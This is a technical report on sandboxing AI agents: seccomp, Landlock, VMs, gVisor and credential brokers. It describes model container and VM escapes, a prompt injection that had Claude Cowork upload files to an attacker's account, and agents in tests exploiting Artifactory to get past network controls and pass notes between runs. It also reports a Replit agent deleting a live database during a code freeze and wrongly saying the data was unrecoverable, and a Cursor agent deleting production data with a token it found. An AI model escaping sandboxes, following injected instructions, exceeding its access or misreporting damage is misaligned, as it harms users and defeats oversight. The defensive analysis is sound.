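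A seccomp filter is more useful when these other mechanisms already protect the files. A command that can't reach the credentials directly might try to exploit a kernel flaw, and the filter leaves it fewer system calls to attack. The filter can't protect against a flaw in the calls that every program needs.

### The race between check and use

A supervisor can read values that a filter can't, such as a file name stored in the process's memory. When the filter returns "notify", the kernel pauses the process and sends the supervisor the details of the call. The supervisor can then refuse the call, perform the operation itself, or tell the kernel to continue with the call.

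Letting an approved call continue is risky because the kernel reads the file name from memory again after the supervisor has checked it. Suppose the supervisor approves a call to open a source file. Before the kernel rereads the name, another part of the same program can replace it with the name of the credentials file, and the kernel then opens that file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

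For this reason, the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that supervisors "must not be used to make security policy decisions". They are intended to let a more privileged process help a less privileged one, for example by mounting a disk for a container. If the supervisor lets a call continue, some other protection must still block anything unsafe.

Garfinkel had run into the same problem while building Janus, an early sandbox whose supervisor approved or refused system calls. Janus copied arguments into kernel memory before checking them, so that the program couldn't change them afterwards. But another process could still change which file a name referred to between the check and the use, by moving a folder or redirecting a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). Garfinkel tried to prevent such changes by forbidding more and more calls, but each attempt left a gap.

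Janus also had trouble tracking the kernel's state. It recorded each network socket's type at creation, but its developers had overlooked a call that could make the record wrong. They were experienced Unix programmers and others had reviewed the code, yet nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel's solution was to ask the kernel for the socket's type each time. *Landlock* (2024) similarly argues against relying on a supervisor, because security then depends on both the kernel and the supervisor being correct.

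For web traffic, a proxy outside the sandbox can avoid the memory race. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, lets each command reach the network only through a proxy that blocks forbidden destinations. The proxy receives its own copy of the request, so the command can't change that copy after the check.

### How Sandlock divides the work

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) describes a sandbox for agents that uses a supervisor only for decisions that depend on what a command does while running. The sandbox doesn't need administrator rights or namespaces. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the software.

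| Part of Sandlock | What it handles |
|---|---|
| Landlock | Access to files, rules based only on TCP ports, and some communication with other processes |
| Fixed seccomp rules | Calls that Sandlock always refuses, and the choice of calls to send to the supervisor |
| Supervisor | Destination hosts, web requests, the arguments of new programs, and limits on memory and processes |

To start a command, Sandlock creates a child process and sets "no new privileges", according to Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*. It then applies Landlock, installs the seccomp filter and waits for the supervisor to be ready. Finally, it closes inherited files and connections, apart from standard input and output, and loads the command.

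Sandlock handles the race differently depending on the call. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination from the command's memory, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. The kernel never returns to the original request, so changing it after the copy has no effect. Before inspecting a new program's arguments, the supervisor freezes every process that could alter them. If it can't, it refuses to start the program. Landlock checks file permissions inside the kernel.

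This design uses the supervisor for security decisions, which the Linux manual advises against, but it addresses the race behind that advice. It still depends on the supervisor's code being correct, as *Landlock* warns. Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of code, far smaller than the kernel but large enough to contain mistakes.

In the reference case, a developer could give the setup script access to the workspace and one package server. Landlock would then stop the script from reading the credentials or deleting documents elsewhere, and the supervisor would block connections to any other server. The script could still download its libraries, which it could not do in the bubblewrap sandbox without a network. The developer's harness could also have Sandlock cut off the network once installation finished and the tests began.

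Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method and path, for example by allowing downloads from a site but not uploads. It can read encrypted requests only if the command trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Otherwise, it can only check where the connection goes.

Wang and Zheng ran ten tests of Sandlock, and all gave the expected result. Sandlock blocked access to files and hosts outside the policy, allowed access to those inside it, and enforced limits on processes and memory. The tests show that the basic rules work, but they are weak evidence that Sandlock would stop a determined attacker, because none of them involved changing a request after it was checked and before it was used.

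Starting a command with Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds when measured, including about 5 milliseconds of overhead, while Docker took about 44 times as long. Starting 100 commands in separate sandboxes would add about half a second with Sandlock and about 26 seconds with Docker. Keeping one Docker container open for all the commands would avoid most of Docker's delay.

Redis, a database program, handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. That test mostly measured the effect of the fixed rules. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, a round trip between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The delay would matter for programs that exchange many small messages, but would hardly affect an agent that waits a second or more for a model's reply.

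By default, Sandlock will not run on Linux kernels older than 6.12. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (August 2026) includes settings that let Sandlock run on those kernels with some protections weakened or disabled. Those settings have to be off for Sandlock to fail closed.

Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, because the command still uses the host's kernel. For services that run code from many potentially hostile customers on one machine, they recommend a microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel.

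## When is a virtual machine worth its cost?

A virtual machine (VM) gives the agent's commands their own kernel, so a command that exploits a kernel flaw takes over that kernel and not the host's. The VM also uses some extra memory, slows the work somewhat, and stops some tools from working. A VM is clearly worthwhile on a server that runs code for many strangers. On a developer's laptop, it depends on how likely the agent's code is to attack the kernel, and security specialists disagree about that.

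### What changes when the agent has its own kernel

Modern processors can run a second kernel, called the guest kernel, beside the host's. The processor stops the guest from reading the host's memory, using features built into the chip (VT-x on Intel, AMD-V on AMD). On Linux, a hypervisor in the host kernel called KVM controls these features. An ordinary program called a virtual machine monitor sets up the guest's memory and simulates its hardware, such as a disk and a network card.

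Suppose an agent runs `cat README.md` in a VM that has a simulated disk. `cat` makes its usual `openat` call, which the guest kernel handles. If the guest kernel needs data from the disk, it requests a block by number, and the monitor reads that block from a large file on the host. The host kernel receives neither the `openat` call nor the file's name. An attacker who controls the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the simulated devices, the hypervisor or the processor to reach the host.

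A virtual machine removes a trade-off that limits seccomp filters. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu system needs 224 system calls to run without problems, so a container's filter has to leave most of the kernel exposed or break some programs. A guest kernel can offer every call because the design assumes that an attacker may control it. The virtual machine monitor makes system calls on the host, but they are mostly common ones, and the paper cites research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code.

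The amount of code at this boundary depends on the monitor. QEMU, a widely used one, can simulate more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda cloud service, simulates only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, in about 50,000 lines. Both rely on KVM, which adds about 120,000 more. Anderson's reference monitor must be small enough to verify completely, and even Firecracker with KVM is too large for that.

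Firecracker's designers therefore planned for a flaw in Firecracker itself. Before the guest starts, a component called the jailer puts the monitor into its own namespaces, drops its privileges and applies a seccomp filter that allows only 24 system calls. This filter would be too strict for a coding agent's shell, but it suits the monitor, a small program that always needs the same system calls.

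Firecracker also gives the guest a simulated disk instead of a shared folder, because code that handles whole file systems is large and complex. This is awkward for a coding agent that has to work on files on the developer's laptop. The developer can copy the project into the VM and copy the results back, or use a different monitor that shares the folder but exposes more of the host's code to the guest.

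### MicroVMs, Kata Containers and gVisor

A full VM simulates enough of a computer to run almost any operating system. A microVM leaves out old or rarely used hardware so that it starts faster and exposes less code. Firecracker, for example, can't start Windows without significant changes.

Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside lightweight VMs, so each container or small group of containers gets its own kernel. Teams can keep their existing images and manage the containers with Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers.

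gVisor takes a different approach and doesn't need a VM. It places a program called the Sentry between the command and the host kernel. The Sentry implements about 200 Linux system calls itself and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the host, according to shayon.dev. A second program, the Gofer, opens files on the Sentry's behalf. A flaw in how Linux handles a call usually doesn't matter if the Sentry handles that call instead. To escape, an attacker would need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another to get from there to the host.

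| Option | What answers the command's system calls | What an attacker would have to break next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host kernel | Nothing, if the flaw is in the host kernel |
| gVisor | The Sentry, an ordinary program | The host kernel, through about 70 calls |
| Kata Containers | A guest kernel | A lightweight VM's devices or hypervisor |
| Firecracker microVM | A guest kernel | A few simulated devices or KVM, then the jailer |
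| Full VM with QEMU | A guest kernel | Any of the devices in use, or KVM |

*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems*, a 2025 paper, rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because the host still handles some system calls, but notes that Kata is slower than Docker. NVIDIA also prefers a full VM to gVisor, and gVisor to a shared kernel. Wang and Zheng point out that gVisor can cause trouble for build tools that depend on fine details of Linux's behavior.

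Companies have chosen differently for similar work. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs on the company's servers during claude.ai chats. The system described in *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs each agent job in a separate Firecracker VM because its designers judged that no stronger isolation would start quickly enough.

### Start-up time, memory and speed

In Agache and colleagues' tests, Firecracker started a guest and reached the application's code in less than 125 milliseconds. It used about 3 MB of memory per VM beyond the memory given to the guest, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. These figures depend on a stripped-down guest kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel of the time took another 900 milliseconds to start, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't simulate.

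Disk and network access were slower in a Firecracker guest. It could do about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and its network carried about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. But a single small read took only 49 microseconds longer than on the host, so the slower disk access mostly affects programs that make many reads at once. The designers expected to improve both results, so current versions may do better.

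A more recent paper, *Caging the Agents* (2026), describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, which added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20–40% slower. Users would hardly notice the network delay, since the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. The slower reads didn't matter either, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Slower reads could matter more to a coding agent that compiles a large project after every edit.

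The added time also depends on how often the harness starts a new VM. Suppose an agent runs 100 commands, with one model reply before each, and the replies take 50 to 300 seconds in total. If a VM takes 125 milliseconds to start, starting a new one for every command adds 12.5 seconds, or 4% to 25% of the reply time. Keeping one VM for the whole session adds 125 milliseconds.

Wang and Zheng object to VMs mainly for very short tasks, such as a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Starting a VM takes 125 milliseconds, two and a half times as long as running the script. Services can hide this delay by starting VMs in advance. Lambda keeps a small pool of spare VMs, and at that speed one spare is enough for every eight new VMs a second. A service can also save the state of a running VM, with its libraries already installed, and restore copies within milliseconds.

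Reusing one VM takes fewer resources than creating a new one for each task, but access keys, private code and tools from earlier tasks build up inside it, and a later attack can reach them all. NVIDIA suggests rebuilding long-lived VMs on a schedule, such as weekly.

On a laptop, memory and disk space may matter more than start-up time. The VM that Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent used on a Mac had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*. That 4 GB is a quarter of the memory on a 16 GB computer.

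Some everyday tasks also stop working. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, using 23 tests of what a developer can do in them. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the system the paper introduces, each passed 19. SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The paper compares its own system with products that partly serve other purposes, but even the best two failed four tests each.

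A VM can also make it safer for an agent to build and test containers. Docker Sandboxes, which Docker launched in March 2026, give each agent its own kernel and container manager, according to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026). The agent then doesn't need risky access to the host's container manager.

### One kernel flaw, many sandboxes

Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that Docker tried to block with a seccomp rule, shows what a separate kernel can prevent. Linux keeps the contents of recently read files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading them from the disk again. Containers started from the same image share these copies. Copy Fail lets an ordinary process change the cached copy of a file that it only has permission to read. The file on the disk stays the same, but other containers that use the cached copy get the altered version. If the file is a program, they run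 the attacker's code.

Red Hat (2026), which sells a product based on Kata Containers, tested this flaw in July on three copies of the same coding agent. One ran in Kata, one in OpenShell (an NVIDIA sandbox that combines Landlock, a seccomp filter and a network proxy), and one in OpenShell inside Kata. Red Hat also tried to send secrets from each copy to an outside server. It ran both attacks without involving the model, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have refused.

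| Set-up | Sending secrets out | Attack on the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Kata alone | Succeeded | Failed |
| OpenShell alone | Failed | Succeeded |
| OpenShell inside Kata | Failed | Failed |

After each kernel attack, Red Hat started a new container from the same image on the same machine. When the attack had run under OpenShell alone, the new container read the altered file, so the change had spread beyond the sandbox.

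OpenShell's protections were all switched on, but they relied on the kernel that the attack had subverted. Landlock correctly allowed the process to read the file, but the kernel flaw let the process change it too. The proxy had nothing to block because the attack didn't use the network. Red Hat adds that OpenShell's supervisor shares the kernel and its page cache, so a similar attack might alter the program that enforces the rules. Docker, bubblewrap and Sandlock have the same weakness because they also rely on a shared kernel.

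When run inside Kata, the attack changed nothing, partly because Kata's file sharing keeps the host's page cache out of the guest's reach. Even if the attack had altered the guest's own cache, it would not have changed the caches used by the host or by containers outside that VM.

A kernel update or a suitable filter would also have stopped the attack, but the flaw had been in Linux since 2017, and few people had a reason to guard against it before it became public. A VM's separate kernel can protect the host while such a flaw is still unknown. The VM did not stop the theft of secrets, however, because it passes on ordinary network traffic without inspecting it.

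### How well the boundaries hold against capable models

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well models can break out of containers (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). In each of 18 tasks, a model had a shell inside a container and had to read a file outside it. Each container had a known weakness, ranging from a careless setting to a kernel flaw. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in about half of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts.

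The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because solving a task once in five attempts is easier than solving it every time. Mythos Preview could also process 40 times as much text per attempt. But its failures offer little reassurance, because in all 14 the model's attack crashed the sandbox, which then stopped responding.

The researchers built a weakness into every task, so these results don't measure how often a model would escape from a well-configured container on an updated kernel. They do show that a capable model can find and use such a weakness without being told what it is. Many attempts by the earlier models cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could afford many of them. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and add container restrictions inside it.

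The study excluded escapes from VMs, and there is much less evidence about them. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary QEMU/KVM machine three times but did not escape from Firecracker. One researcher ran this test on one computer and told the model to escape, so the result doesn't give a general escape rate. It is consistent with the idea that VMs with fewer simulated devices are harder to attack. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the findings with "It won't work." That is fair for an off-the-shelf VM facing a model that specialises in attacks, but too sweeping for VMs in general.

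Models given goals other than escaping a VM may never test its boundary. In August 2026, AISI described an incident in a series of 122 runs in which seven models worked on security challenges inside VMs. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that no model had escaped its sandbox, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. This is weak evidence that the VMs were strong, since the models could already reach the internet without escaping.

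### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a Linux VM on the user's computer. Cowork is for people who don't program and can't reasonably judge a shell command in an approval prompt, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval.

The VM can access only the workspace folder that the user selects and a `.claude` folder on the host. Users can make a folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Their passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain, and the VM receives only a limited session token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login. If the setup script from the reference case ran in this VM, it could not reach the cloud credentials in the home folder or the documents outside the workspace. It could still damage a writable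 workspace, and it could steal any secrets stored there if it had a way to send them out.

Cowork's VM has six main isolation mechanisms. The guest kernel enforces four of them, so a command that gained root access inside the guest could disable those four. The other two work outside the guest kernel and would keep working. They are probably the hypervisor boundary and vsock, a direct channel between a VM and its host, because Anthropic says those two guard the mounted workspace. Pluto Security also found network filtering on the host, which root access in the guest would not remove by itself.

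How well a VM contains an agent therefore depends largely on the hypervisor and on what the host shares with the VM. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that security researchers had got Cowork out of its local VM and into the host Mac.

#### Moving the agent loop out

In the first version, the agent loop, which sends requests to the model and carries out its tool calls, ran inside the VM too. This design had a security advantage over Claude Code, because no process outside the sandbox could make an exception.

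Running the agent loop inside the VM also meant that Cowork stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem. VMs fail for many ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* includes instructions for Windows users whose VM service has stopped, or whose VM image fails to download because Windows stores new content on another drive.

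Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the code that Claude writes still runs in the VM. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions read and write files in connected folders, fetch web pages and run local plugin servers directly on the user's device, and the application's own permission system controls their access. If that system wrongly allows one of these actions, the VM no longer limits the damage.

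Shell commands fail closed. If the VM is unavailable, they return a "workspace unavailable" error, while the file and web tools continue to work.

#### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When Cowork runs locally, that software can detect the VM but can't inspect the files and processes inside it, because the boundary that stops the agent from reaching the host also blocks the host's monitoring software.

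If an injected instruction made Claude run a malicious program in the VM, the company's usual alarms might therefore not go off. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* also warned that Cowork's activity did not appear in the company's audit logs or in the Compliance API, which gives businesses records of how their staff use Claude. The Compliance API now includes Cowork's activity.

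A company that needs live monitoring could install detection software inside the VM, if the VM's supplier allows it. An attacker with root access to the VM could try to disable that software. Monitoring the VM's network traffic from the host avoids this problem but reveals less about what the agent is doing.

Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, although some existing desktop users can still choose the local VM. Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and its network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the agent can't reconfigure. Running in the cloud protects the user's computer better if the sandbox fails, and it frees the memory the VM would have used. But any local files the agent opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing, and the endpoint software of the user's company can't monitor those servers either.

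### Do coding agents need protection from kernel attacks?

NVIDIA's red team recommends a separate kernel for any agent that runs code. Most software runs code that its developers chose in advance, but a coding agent routinely writes new programs, installs packages and runs both. An attacker who can influence the agent may therefore be able to start attacking the kernel without finding another flaw first.

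A developer who writes at blog.guillaumea.fr reached the opposite conclusion in *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime*. He accepts that VMs isolate best, but considers kernel attacks "well outside the threat model" for a coding agent and VMs not worth the overhead. He argues that anyone seriously worried about kernel attacks shouldn't run the agent on a workstation at all. He was more concerned about an agent that searched the machine's whole file system for a suitable image after he asked for a banner with a company's logo. shayon.dev similarly describes the usual danger on a laptop as an agent that is mostly helpful but sometimes careless or confused.

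NVIDIA assumes that an outsider can get hostile code into the agent's work and is willing to exploit a kernel flaw, whereas the developer assumes that the agent makes mistakes or, at worst, follows a crude instruction to read a password file. Bubblewrap with narrow permissions handles the developer's cases well, and a VM would add little. None of the accidental deletions by Codex and Claude Code in 2025 and 2026 required a kernel flaw.

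They also make different assumptions about the model. If the model can't write a working kernel attack, the attacker has to supply one. Copy Fail made that fairly easy, because a short, reliable attack became public and would fit inside an ordinary package. If the model can write an attack itself, a planted instruction might be enough. The results from Marchand and colleagues make the second case harder to dismiss than it would have been in 2025. An attacker may not be necessary, since Anthropic has observed Claude models "helpfully" escaping a sandbox to finish a task.

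In practice, the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one. It does require limits on network access, on writing outside the workspace and on changing the agent's settings, and bubblewrap can help enforce all three. A VM provides a stronger boundary, but if a developer mounts the whole home folder in it and leaves the network open, the easiest thefts are still possible.

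A VM can also protect against problems other than kernel flaws. The developer's build tools needed one Unix socket, but his Linux sandbox could only allow all of them or none. He allowed them all, which gave the agent access to every socket his account could use, including the one for the program that holds his SSH keys. A VM has no access to the host's sockets unless someone passes them in.

A shared kernel is reasonable for an attentive developer who works on trusted code, installs kernel updates promptly and keeps the sandbox's permissions narrow. The case for a VM is much stronger when an agent works unattended, opens repositories from strangers or uses a model with advanced hacking skills. Starting a new VM for each session takes a fraction of a second with a small guest and a few seconds or less with a standard system. A minimal monitor such as Firecracker is the better choice where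 the work allows it. The host still needs prompt updates because KVM is part of its kernel.

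## What damage gets through when the isolation holds?

A container or virtual machine limits what a command can reach, but an agent needs some access to do its work. A developer typically gives it a project folder, a connection to the model, and perhaps a package server and some access keys. A command that the policy check missed can use all of these too, and the isolation doesn't stop it because the developer allowed that access.

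This damage can come through four kinds of access, and each needs its own defences.

| What the agent has | What a missed command can do with it | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed network destinations | Send data out through a permitted service | Limits on requests and recipients as well as hosts |
| Credentials in the sandbox | Use them immediately, or send them to a thief | A broker that supplies narrow, short-lived credentials |
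| Files in the workspace | Destroy them, or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox | Settings files the agent can't write, mounts without delete rights, snapshots, disposable environments |
| Outside services that accept its requests | Change or delete data on other computers | Separate test data, read-only access, delayed deletion |

A broker is a program outside the sandbox that issues credentials as a task needs them. A snapshot is a saved copy of files or a database at one moment.

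### Files that left through an approved domain

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork could leak a user's files without breaking out of its VM. PromptArmor published the attack two days after Cowork's preview launched, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. To prevent this kind of theft, Cowork allowed outgoing web traffic only to listed domains, as Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The list included api.anthropic.com, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service.

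In the attack, the user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential documents. One file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential for Anthropic's service. When the user asked Claude to work with the files, Claude followed the hidden instructions and used the attacker's key to upload a document to Anthropic's file storage. The document arrived in the attacker's account, and the user never had to approve anything.

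The VM kept Claude inside the selected folder, and the proxy correctly confirmed that the upload was going to an approved domain. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly". But the proxy didn't check whose account would receive the data, so it didn't stop the theft.

Using a more capable model didn't prevent the attack. PromptArmor first demonstrated it on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, and then extracted customer data through Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. These demonstrations don't measure how often the attack would succeed. PromptArmor also says that Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged the report but didn't fix the weakness.

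Anthropic fixed this in Cowork by adding another proxy, inside the VM, to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries the session token that Anthropic issued to that VM, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, a command with root access in the VM might be able to interfere with the proxy. Claude Code's network proxy, by contrast, runs outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*.

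Anthropic now describes each entry in the list of domains as a "capability grant", whereas it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It changed the description because allowing a domain also allows every function the agent can reach through it. Cowork needed api.anthropic.com to contact the model, but the same entry permitted uploads to any Anthropic account. Before adding a domain, a developer should find out whether strangers can receive data through it.

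### Limiting what a permitted connection can do

Many ordinary domains fail that test. Docker warns that allowing github.com gives an agent access to everything on the site, including other users' content, and a way to send data out. According to Docker's *Policies*, the "Balanced" network policy allows code hosts, package managers and AI services by default, while "Locked Down" allows nothing until the user adds it. Even a fixed list can be long, and the strict policy in *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, allows 205 domains.

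An agent can also misuse a permitted service that seems to have a narrow purpose. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes an incident in OpenAI's internal security tests, where agents had access to Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. The agents used its shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between test runs, and later exploited flaws in Artifactory to get past the network controls. Rules limiting which destinations the agents could contact would not have prevented either, because Artifactory was a permitted destination. Houlamy and colleagues compared eight systems for testing agents, including their own, and concluded that none fully prevents this kind of misuse.

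More detailed rules can prevent some of this damage. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, can check a request's path and method as well as its host, as Sandlock can. This lets a developer permit downloads but not uploads. The proxy blocks any request that no rule allows. It also has a trial mode that records what a new policy would block, so developers can find mistakes before enforcing it.

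*Avalon-M1* also recommends tailoring the rules to the task, because even a permitted download can be a problem. For instance, an agent asked to fix a bug as an exercise could download a newer version of the package that already contains the fix.

A proxy helps only if programs can't go around it. *Permission Denied* adds a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from child processes. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which servers can answer DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address, because the queries can carry stolen data. Filters can also have flaws. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let agents send data outside the approved network (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

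Network access can also change during a task. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can apply one policy during setup and switch to a stricter one before the agent's first command, closing every connection opened under the old policy. Wang and Zheng propose dividing tasks further, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content. This works well for analysing a downloaded file, but it is harder when the agent has to choose which web page to open next based on the pages it has read.

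For email and payments, the most useful limit is on the recipient. *Environment Steering* (2026) explains that if the user's request names the recipient and the policy permits no other, private data can't reach an attacker, whatever the message contains. The policy doesn't have to recognise confidential text, which is difficult once a model has rewritten it. But sometimes the request doesn't name the recipient, as when a user asks an agent to pay a bill and the account number is in the bill. *Environment Steering* would then require the number to come from that bill and scan the bill for injected instructions, but the scan can miss them.

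### A live database that the sandbox can't protect

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

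SaaStr, Lemkin's community for software founders, traces the loss to the agent's direct access to the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr hadn't realised that the test version of the app used the same database. It had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but these were only text for the model to read, and the database still accepted the agent's commands.

A container or VM around the agent would not have prevented the deletion. A database server runs a command if it arrives over an allowed connection with valid credentials, and the server usually can't detect whether the sender is in a sandbox. The agent's kernel handles only the network traffic and has no information about which records the command will delete. Protecting the data requires changing what the database lets the agent do.

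After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. People investigating such an accident should check the backups themselves, since an agent's account of the damage may be wrong.

Replit responded by giving each app separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Read-only access prevents deletion, but an agent that can send data out could still leak what it reads.

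Mistakes can still reach the production database despite the separation. The agent can change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the app applies that change to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. A person still makes the final decision, but a working copy of the app gives them much more information than a line of shell code.

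Developers can also undo the separation by accident. Replit's restriction covers only the production database it manages, but some projects store credentials for another database among their secrets. If the agent can use those credentials, it has whatever access they grant.

### Credentials that allow more than the task needs

In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted live data belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the customer's machine for Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent used the token to delete a production storage volume.

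According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS said it had created the token only to manage domain names and had no warning that the token could delete data. Railway confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

A sandbox that hid the token would have prevented this, as long as the token wasn't in the workspace. But an agent that manages servers needs some credential. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the current task requires, preferably through a broker that supplies short-lived tokens on request. If the task is to find out why an app crashed, for example, the broker could issue a token that lets the agent read one project's logs for 15 minutes.

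The time limit and the narrow permissions protect against different kinds of damage. A short lifetime gives an attacker who steals the token little time to use it. But the agent deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds, so a fresh token with a 15-minute limit would still have allowed the deletion. Withholding permission to delete volumes would have prevented it.

A broker can also keep the real credential out of the sandbox. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* describes a Claude Code setting that does this. In "mask" mode, a command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real credential when a request leaves the sandbox. The "deny" mode blocks access to the credential. Masking prevents a command from copying the credential, but the command can still do whatever the credential permits by sending requests through the proxy.

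*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that manage servers through Kubernetes. The agent has no network route to the service that controls the servers, so it sends requests through a gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials and make the changes. The developer can then leave dangerous operations out of the tools. For example, the agent might be able to restart a program but not delete its storage.

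None of this would have stopped the Cowork theft, because the attacker supplied the key. A developer therefore has to control which credentials can leave the sandbox as well as which enter it.

### Workspace files that other programs run

The purpose of an agent's task is usually to change the workspace, and programs outside the sandbox later read those changes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports cases in several coding products where trusted programs outside a sandbox ran files that an agent had written inside it.

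Settings files are the clearest danger. According to Anthropic's documentation, they determine which hooks and local tool servers Claude Code starts, and both run outside its sandbox with the user's full access. A ban on agents changing settings files also has to cover creating them, because many tools load a settings file as soon as one appears in the expected place.

Unlike NVIDIA, Cohen and colleagues would allow such changes if the user explicitly approves them. NVIDIA's absolute ban is safer because people often approve harmful actions, but it also blocks the agent when the developer wants it to change the settings.

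Blocking an agent from changing settings doesn't restrict the ordinary code it writes. If a developer asks an agent to improve the tests and then runs them in a normal terminal, the agent's code runs with the developer's permissions. Making the tests read-only would prevent the agent from doing the task. The developer can instead run the tests in the sandbox and review the changes before running anything outside it. Cohen and colleagues also recommend applying the agent's limits to the editor's helper programs and keeping a record of which files the agent wrote.

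Developers can exempt a tool from Claude Code's sandbox if it doesn't work inside. Anthropic's documentation warns against exempting a tool that takes its instructions from a file in the workspace, because the agent can edit the file and then run the tool with the user's full access.

Planted text can also outlast a session, because many agents keep notes or project instructions and reload them at the start of each new one. Anthropic points out that a single instruction injected into one of these files can therefore affect weeks of later work. It expects scans of these files at startup to become more common.

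### Limiting and undoing destruction

Cowork can mount a folder without giving the agent permission to delete files. This suits work such as sorting receipts, where the agent adds files and rarely needs to remove any, and it would stop a mistaken clean-up command from emptying the folder. The agent can still destroy a document by overwriting it, so irreplaceable files should be read-only or backed up elsewhere.

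Any program that enforces such limits has to account for symbolic links, since a link in a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. Anthropic advises following the link to its real destination before checking whether the agent may use the path, because a check on the link's own location would approve the file outside the folder.

Snapshots make destruction reversible only if the agent can't delete them too. A project's Git history, the record of its earlier versions, is usually in the workspace, where a command the policy check misses can erase it along with the code. In the PocketOS case, the request that deleted the volume also made its backups appear unavailable. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

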